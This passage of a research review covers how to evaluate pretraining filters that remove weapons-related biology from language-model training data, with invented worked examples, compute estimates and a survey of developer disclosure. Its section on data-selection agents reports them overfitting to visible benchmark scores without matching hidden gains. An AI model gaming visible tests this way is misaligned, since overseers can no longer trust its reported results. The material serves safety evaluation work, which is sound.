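Anthropic used WMDP questions both to produce the harmful documents for scoring the classifiers and to test the trained models. The classifier that Chen and colleagues chose was trained on separately labelled examples, for which they cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, so the WMDP answers probably had no direct influence on what it flagged. The team's check of flagged samples also suggests that the filter removed weapons-related material, not just text resembling exam answers. Using the same questions for both purposes did not guarantee a good result, since the filter that included the top-scoring classifier failed to lower the WMDP score.

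Repeated scoring is a bigger concern in this experiment because Chen and colleagues chose the filter using the same questions on which they reported the 33% reduction. Finding out whether that choice suits WMDP in particular would require testing on a different set of questions.

The retain domain has a similar overlap, because MMLU's chemistry and biology questions supplied both the harmless test documents and the main test of harmless abilities. If a classifier keeps textbook science, both it and the model trained on the filtered data would score well, even if the classifier removed many harmless laboratory protocols. The other tests, on prose, code and mathematics, wouldn't reveal that loss.

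### Gains on visible and hidden tests

Neither project measured how much of its filter's effect carries over to independently written hazard questions. The closest evidence comes from agents (language models with tools) that choose training data to make a model more capable.

Kang and colleagues gave agents a pool of 665,000 training examples, mostly images with text, and asked each to select 10,000 for fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model. After each round, each agent saw the model's scores on eight benchmarks and could revise its selection. Each agent's result was its best round on the same benchmarks.

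This way of scoring rewards luck. When the researchers made ten random selections, the models averaged 31.9 and the best one scored 32.5. On average, random selection recovered 37% of the gain from training on the whole pool, and the best run recovered 45%. The best agent averaged 33.7 over three sessions, so luck is unlikely to explain all of its improvement. But scores kept rising as the researchers extended the search from ten rounds to 50. With a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, the best of 50 equally good selections would beat the best of ten by about 0.2 points on average. Kang and colleagues list overfitting to visible tests among the common failures of such agents, and suggest hidden tests as one remedy.

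*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions hidden from the agents that searched for their training data. The agents searched for data in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code over five rounds, and saw scores on a separate set of questions for each subject. The researchers then took the model from the round with the best visible score and tested it on the hidden questions. Averaged over the five subjects and three starting models, the hidden scores changed by +2.3, +0.6 and −0.3 points for the three agents. By the last round, hidden mathematics scores had fallen for all nine combinations of agent and starting model.

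These figures show that choosing by visible scores can produce little real improvement, but they cover only the hidden tests, so they don't show how much of the visible gain disappeared. Some gains did carry over to the hidden tests. In code, where the hidden questions came from a different benchmark, the best agent raised two of the three starting models by 6.9 and 12.6 points. Wang and colleagues also describe a case in which visible and hidden scores rose together, though the hidden gain averaged only about 0.3 points. They compare their project with five earlier benchmarks for agents that do this kind of work, none of which includes a held-out test.

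The choice of test questions can also change how methods rank. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) compares three kinds of self-improvement method for agents and reports that their order reversed on harder tasks or tasks of a different type. A developer choosing between two hazard filters could likewise find that one does better on WMDP and the other on questions about neighbouring subjects.

The analogy with filters is loose, because an agent that can pick from thousands of datasets has many more ways to fit a test than a developer who adjusts one threshold. The risk of fitting a filter to the test would be much greater if a person or an agent revised a list of 6,000 keywords after every WMDP score.

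### Holding out whole subtopics

The developer can test for fitting most directly by leaving some subtopics out of the material used to build the filter. The developer has to remove every paper, rewritten version and web page on those subtopics before anyone extracts keywords or trains a classifier. Holding out random papers is a much weaker test, because the remaining papers on the same subject contain most of the same terms.

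With WMDP's six biology categories, a developer could build one filter from three of them and another from the other three, then train a model with each. Here are invented accuracies, in percent:

| | No filter | Filter from categories 1–3 | Filter from categories 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on categories 1–3 | 45 | 31 | 39 |
| Questions on categories 4–6 | 41 | 36 | 29 |

The filters lower accuracy by 14 and 12 points (13 on average) on the categories they were built from, but by only 5 and 6 points (5.5 on average) on the other categories. They are therefore less than half as effective on topics they weren't built for. A difference in difficulty between the groups of questions can't explain this result, because each group appears once on each side of the comparison.

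Suppose the developer builds the final filter from all six categories and it lowers the WMDP score by 13 points. If the six categories make up half of the hazardous biology that matters, and the filter lowers accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, the true drop is 9.25 points. The benchmark then overstates the drop by 3.75 points, which matches the formula with q = 1 and s = 0.5. Nobody knows the real value of s, so the developer should report both 13 and 5.5 instead of a single estimate in between.

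These numbers could be wrong in either direction. A filter built from six categories has more examples to learn from than one built from three, so it may do better on unfamiliar topics. But WMDP's categories are closely related, and a filter built from papers on pandemic pathogens will catch a lot of general virology. It may catch much less on a hazardous subject unrelated to viruses.

### Questions from other authors

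Held-out subtopics still come from the benchmark's own list, so testing on them can't reveal a subject that the list omits. To find such gaps, the developer needs questions by people who used their own sources and decided for themselves what is dangerous. The 122 sensitive questions that the WMDP team kept private don't qualify, because they come from the same project as the public ones. Many independent tests are too hard for the small models used in filtering experiments, or need images, so somebody may have to write an easier set.

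Two question sets usually differ in difficulty, so comparing drops in percentage points is misleading. It is fairer to divide each drop by the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. If filtering lowers accuracy from 45% to 33% on WMDP and from 37% to 33% on a second four-choice set, it removes 60% of the margin on the first and 33% on the second. The developer should also check the new questions for clues to the correct answer, such as its length, and should not let the filter's own classifier decide which questions belong in the set.

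### A set that nobody looks at

To guard against fitting the filter to the questions through repeated scoring, the developer can withhold one set of questions from everyone who works on the filter until they have fixed the keywords, classifier and threshold. Someone else then scores the final filtered and unfiltered models once on that set. If the team changes the filter because of the result, it needs another unseen set to test the next version.

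Holding out a random half of WMDP would correct for some of the fitting that comes from repeated scoring, but both halves share the same source papers and definition. The questions are also public, so a recent language model that writes keywords or labels may have been trained on them. A private set avoids this problem, and the WMDP team's 122 questions could serve as one. With so few questions, though, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance.

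### Comparing questions by source paper

A developer who knows which paper each question came from can compare the drop on questions whose papers helped build the filter with the drop on the rest. Outsiders can't do this for WMDP, because the project has not published each question's source paper. But O'Brien and colleagues generated their own 1,000 questions from individual abstracts, so they could run the comparison on models they have already trained.

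If those abstracts are a random sample of the collection, about 620 of them come from papers in the classifier's training split and 380 from the others. Assuming the same error per question as in the earlier paired-score example, the difference between the two drops would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The comparison would reliably detect a difference of about ten points, roughly the size of the filters' whole effect on WMDP. It could detect a filter that works only on the papers in its training split, but not one that works somewhat better on them.

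The difference would probably be small, given how well the blocklist detected papers that had supplied none of its keywords. A small difference would rule out the crudest kind of fitting, where the filter removes particular papers and little else. It would not show how well the filter works on unfamiliar topics, because both groups of papers come from the same collection.

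## Choosing a filter with both kinds of measurement

Chen and colleagues narrowed six classification methods to one filter in two steps. They scored the methods on synthetic documents, then trained models on the output of three filters. A developer can improve on this by using real documents in the first step and adding two later steps. Each step takes more resources than the one before, so it makes sense to reject as many filters as possible early.

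### From six filters to one

Suppose a developer has six candidate filters for dangerous biology. All the scores in this example are invented.

The developer first needs labelled pages from the collection the model will train on. A random sample would contain almost no hazardous pages, so the developer pools the pages that each candidate filter scores highest, adds some that experts find by searching, and has experts label them all without knowing how each page was found. The developer then sets every filter to remove 5% of the tokens in the collection. Because they all remove the same amount, recall, precision and F1 depend only on how many hazardous tokens each filter catches, and rank the filters in the same order. The developer can therefore compare the filters by recall alone and break it down by topic.

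| Filter | Recall, all topics | Recall, worst topic | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 93% | 81% | Keep |
| Keyword list, then classifier | 95% | 84% | Keep |
| Document classifier | 96% | 52% | Reject |
| Document classifier, then prompted model | 88% | 70% | Reject |
| Word-pair classifier | 79% | 60% | Reject |
| Token classifier | 94% | 79% | Keep |

The developer had decided in advance to require 90% recall overall and 75% on every topic. The document classifier has the highest overall recall but fails because it misses almost half of one topic. The three filters that pass are too close to rank, since with 150 hazardous pages per topic the standard error can be about three percentage points. Labelled documents can show where a filter misses known hazardous text, but they can't reveal hazardous text that neither the six filters nor the expert searches found.

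Next, the developer trains models of 500 million parameters on the output of each surviving filter, at three thresholds with two seeds each. For comparison there are four unfiltered runs and two runs of a matched-removal control that loses only harmless biology. Models this small do badly on exam questions, so the developer uses task loss. Each cell gives the increase on weapons-related answers, then the increase on harmless biology answers, in nats:

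| Filter | 2% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.35 / 0.10 | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.70 / 0.41 |
| Keyword list, then classifier | 0.48 / 0.08 | 0.71 / 0.15 | 0.78 / 0.33 |
| Token classifier | 0.60 / 0.07 | 0.95 / 0.16 | 1.02 / 0.35 |
| Harmless biology only (control) | not run | 0.12 / 0.26 | not run |

The keyword list by itself is worse on both measures at every threshold, so the developer drops it. Going from 5% to 10% gains only 0.07 nats on weapons-related answers and loses almost 0.2 on harmless biology, so the developer stays at 5%. The token classifier is ahead, but part of its lead may come from the model's unfamiliarity with the removed words, so the developer takes both remaining filters to the next stage.

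Small training runs can rule out a filter that barely affects the trained model, or one that has no more effect than removing any biology text would. They won't detect a filter that fails only on larger models, or one that leaves in a few documents that only a larger model could learn from.

For confirmation, the developer trains three-billion-parameter models, with three seeds per filter, four unfiltered runs and two control runs. Starting every run from the same partly trained, unfiltered model would save compute, but it would understate the filters' effect, because Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training. The table gives cloze accuracy in percent. The unseen questions come from other authors, and nobody working on the filters has used them.

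| Questions | No filter | Keyword list, then classifier | Token classifier | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, weapons-related | 41 | 30 | 28 | 39 |
| Unseen, weapons-related | 38 | 33 | 29 | 36 |
| Harmless biology | 52 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

On the public questions, the two filters are practically tied. On the unseen ones, the token classifier removes 69% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, while the other filter removes 38%, perhaps because that filter's keywords came from the same papers as the public questions. With 1,000 unseen questions and error sizes like those in the earlier examples, the four-point gap in accuracy is about 2.5 times its standard error. The developer chooses the token classifier, but the result doesn't show that a much larger model trained on the same text would be safe.

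Last, reviewers read documents that passed the filter. If they read n random documents and find nothing hazardous, the true share of hazardous documents could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean documents, that limit is 0.1%, or up to 410,000 hazardous documents in a collection as large as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare text, so reviewers should concentrate on documents that scored just below the threshold, those in other languages or unusual formats, and those that answer questions the filtered model still gets right.

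In the example, they find tables of growth conditions that contain hardly any biological words. The developer adds such tables to the classifier's training examples and repeats the tests on the revised filter. A single severely hazardous document found in an audit can be reason enough to reject a filter, even though it would never show up in an average. But an audit can't prove that no others remain.

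### What the stages cost

A common estimate of training compute, in arithmetic operations, is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The estimate can be low. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 instead of 6, mainly because they recomputed some intermediate results to save memory.

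Here is what the example would cost if the final model had 70 billion parameters:

| Training runs | Parameters | Tokens per run | Operations per run | Runs | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 0.5 billion | 10 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 24 | 7.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Confirmation | 3 billion | 300 billion | 5.4 × 10²¹ | 12 | 6.5 × 10²² |
| Final model | 70 billion | 10 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |

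The small runs and confirmation runs together take about 1.6% as much compute as the final model, nearly all of it for confirmation. At the processing speed that O'Brien and colleagues measured, the 24 small runs would take eight processors about two days, and the 12 confirmation runs would take 128 processors about ten and a half days.

A classifier only needs the two operations per parameter. If it has M parameters and reads a share s of the tokens, its cost relative to training is

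$$\frac{2MsD}{6ND} = \frac{sM}{3N}$$

Running a 395-million-parameter classifier on all the training data would take 1.9% as much compute as training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 0.19% as much as training a 70-billion-parameter model. O'Brien and colleagues ran a blocklist first, so the classifier had to process only a small share of the data.

The figure of 0.83% of training compute covers both building and running the filter. Generating rewritten documents to train the classifier took about half of that. Running the classifier over all the training text took only 0.25%, so a second classifier trained on the same labels would add little compute. One small training run in the example takes less than half as many operations as that pass over the text.

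Counting operations understates the processor time that filtering took, though. The filtering ran for about a day and a half on 80 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is 18% of the 15,632 that one training run needed. The processors presumably spent much of that time waiting for text, and better engineering could reduce the wait.

### When the measurements disagree

| Result | Likely causes | Next test |
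|---|---|---|
| High F1, no drop in the trained model | The unfiltered model was too weak to show a drop; the test documents differ from the training text; the surviving text repeats the same facts | Check the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, then score the complete filter on labelled pages from the training collection |
| Low F1, large drop | The test set has unusually many difficult harmless documents; the filter removed most of the subject; the filter fits the test questions | Test harmless questions on neighbouring subjects, run a matched-removal control, and use unseen questions |
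| Loss up, accuracy unchanged | Accuracy was already near guessing; the model lost vocabulary or style but few facts; the answer options give clues | Use cloze scoring, show the model only the options, then repeat with a larger model |
| Accuracy down, written answers unchanged | Ordinary pages still mention the practical facts; the exam asks about more specialised ones; the judge rewards vague answers | Ask for the exam facts in writing, have experts grade each step, and search the surviving text for the correct answers |

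Chen and colleagues' two-step filter is an example of high F1 with no drop, and the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* is an example of low F1 with a large drop. Rathi and Radford's document filter comes close to the last case, because it hurt exam scores much more than written answers.

A developer should start with the explanations that can be tested without new training. For instance, if the unfiltered model scores close to chance, relabelling thousands of documents would waste effort.

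### Which score to tune on

A developer can use labelled documents to quickly test many keyword lists, training sets and thresholds. Small training runs take only hours, but the effect of raising recall from 94% to 95% would probably be smaller than the variation between seeds.

Labelled documents also let the developer require a filter to remove particular pages. Experts can list pages so dangerous that any acceptable filter must catch all of them. The developer can check this by running the filter on those pages, which no training run of a practical size can replace, and doesn't need to repeat the check for larger models.

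One reason to tune a filter on trained models is that document scores don't account for repeated facts or for what a model can infer from related text. Recall gives every page the same weight, but removing the last copy of a procedure could matter more than removing ten other copies. A developer who tuned only on recall could keep improving the score without reducing the model's hazardous capabilities.

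The best compromise is probably to tune the filter on labeled documents and use trained models only for the few larger decisions, such as which kind of filter to use and roughly how much text to remove. Using the hazard questions this rarely also limits how much the filter can overfit to them. If the trained models can still answer hazard questions on a topic despite the filter's high recall, the developer should change the labels for that topic before tuning further.

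### Filtering by estimated influence

A filter could instead remove the text that most improves a model's answers to hazardous questions, whether or not the text looks hazardous. This would combine the two kinds of score, because each document's label would be an estimate of its effect on a trained model.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tried this with biology. They took the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from WMDP's hazardous papers. They then used MAGIC, a method that works backwards through the whole training run, to estimate how much each token had helped on the robust WMDP questions. When they repeated the fine-tuning without the most influential 10% of tokens, the evaluation loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

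So the method clearly found tokens that mattered. However, a rise of 0.062 nats lowers the typical probability of a correct token by only 6%. The experiment also didn't compare influence with an ordinary topic classifier, the comparison a developer needs. The evaluation apparently used the same questions that guided the removal, so the result may be partly fitted to them.

The most accurate method, MAGIC, is hard to use on a pretraining collection because it needs saved states from throughout training. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned 400 copies of GPT-2 on different subsets of a dataset and compared the measured effects with each method's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the finished model, and of the three methods, TrackStar scales best to large datasets.

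The methods that need less compute also have trouble finding the training examples that support a fact. When Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten highest-scoring examples for a fact, on average at most 35% supported it, though this was still better than keyword search. For one grammatical feature, however, keyword search found the right examples every time, while influence methods reached only 30%.

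Most direct comparisons between influence methods and classifiers come from fine-tuning for safe behaviour. *DATE-LM* (2025) removed the 30 training examples ranked most unsafe by either an influence method or WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text. In one setting, the model retrained after influence-based removal was safer than the one retrained after WildGuard's. Quirke and colleagues report that earlier work with their software reduced misaligned behaviour about as much as filtering with WildGuard did, and sometimes more.

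*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) accounts for random variation more carefully, using 12 seeds for each filtering experiment. It also tested whether the filter was fitted to the evaluation questions by estimating influence from only half of them. The results didn't change, but the evaluation still included that half, so the test doesn't fully rule out fitting. All of these studies concern a model's behaviour after fine-tuning, and none shows that filtering by influence is better than a topic classifier at keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model during pretraining.

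Repeated facts remain a problem for influence methods because these methods estimate the effect of removing one document at a time. *Rewriting History* (2025) found a similar problem with search methods. After the researchers intervened on the documents that search had linked to certain facts, the models still performed well above the baseline on those facts.

For now, influence looks more useful for auditing a filter than for replacing one. A filter has to catch nearly every copy of a procedure, and a precision of 35% at the top of the list falls far short of that. To explain why a filtered model still answers a question correctly, an auditor only needs to find one surviving source, so three or four useful documents out of ten would be a good result. A developer could also estimate influence on a small sample, train a low-compute classifier to predict it, and test that classifier against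 the other candidate filters.

### What developers disclose

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found no precise details in large developers' statements about filtering. Their sources included Google's technical report on Gemma 3, Meta's announcement of Llama 4, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's cards for deep research, o3 and o4-mini, and gpt-oss.

That review doesn't cover the system cards of 2026. Rathi and Radford wrote in February 2026 that most leading developers use basic filtering for safety, but they cite documents from 2024 and 2025. Neither paper shows whether developers have since become more open.

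Chen and colleagues' post, which Anthropic published in August 2025, is much more informative than the statements O'Brien and colleagues describe. But it leaves out the share of text removed, the size of the models and the number of test questions, and it doesn't connect the filter to any released model.

A WMDP score for a finished model can't show the filter's effect unless the developer also reports one for a matched model trained without the filter.

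Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they removed. Besides Evo 2, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites ESM3-open, a protein model whose training data excludes a large set of viral proteins. Developers can more easily specify what they removed when the data are sequences, which come with the name of the organism, than when they are web pages.

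Developers have good reason to keep some details private, because a list of removed documents would show an attacker what to read. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text they filtered out for that reason, but they released their code and models. They also published the share of documents removed, the blocklist's precision and recall, and the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models. A company could publish the same figures without revealing any hazardous text.
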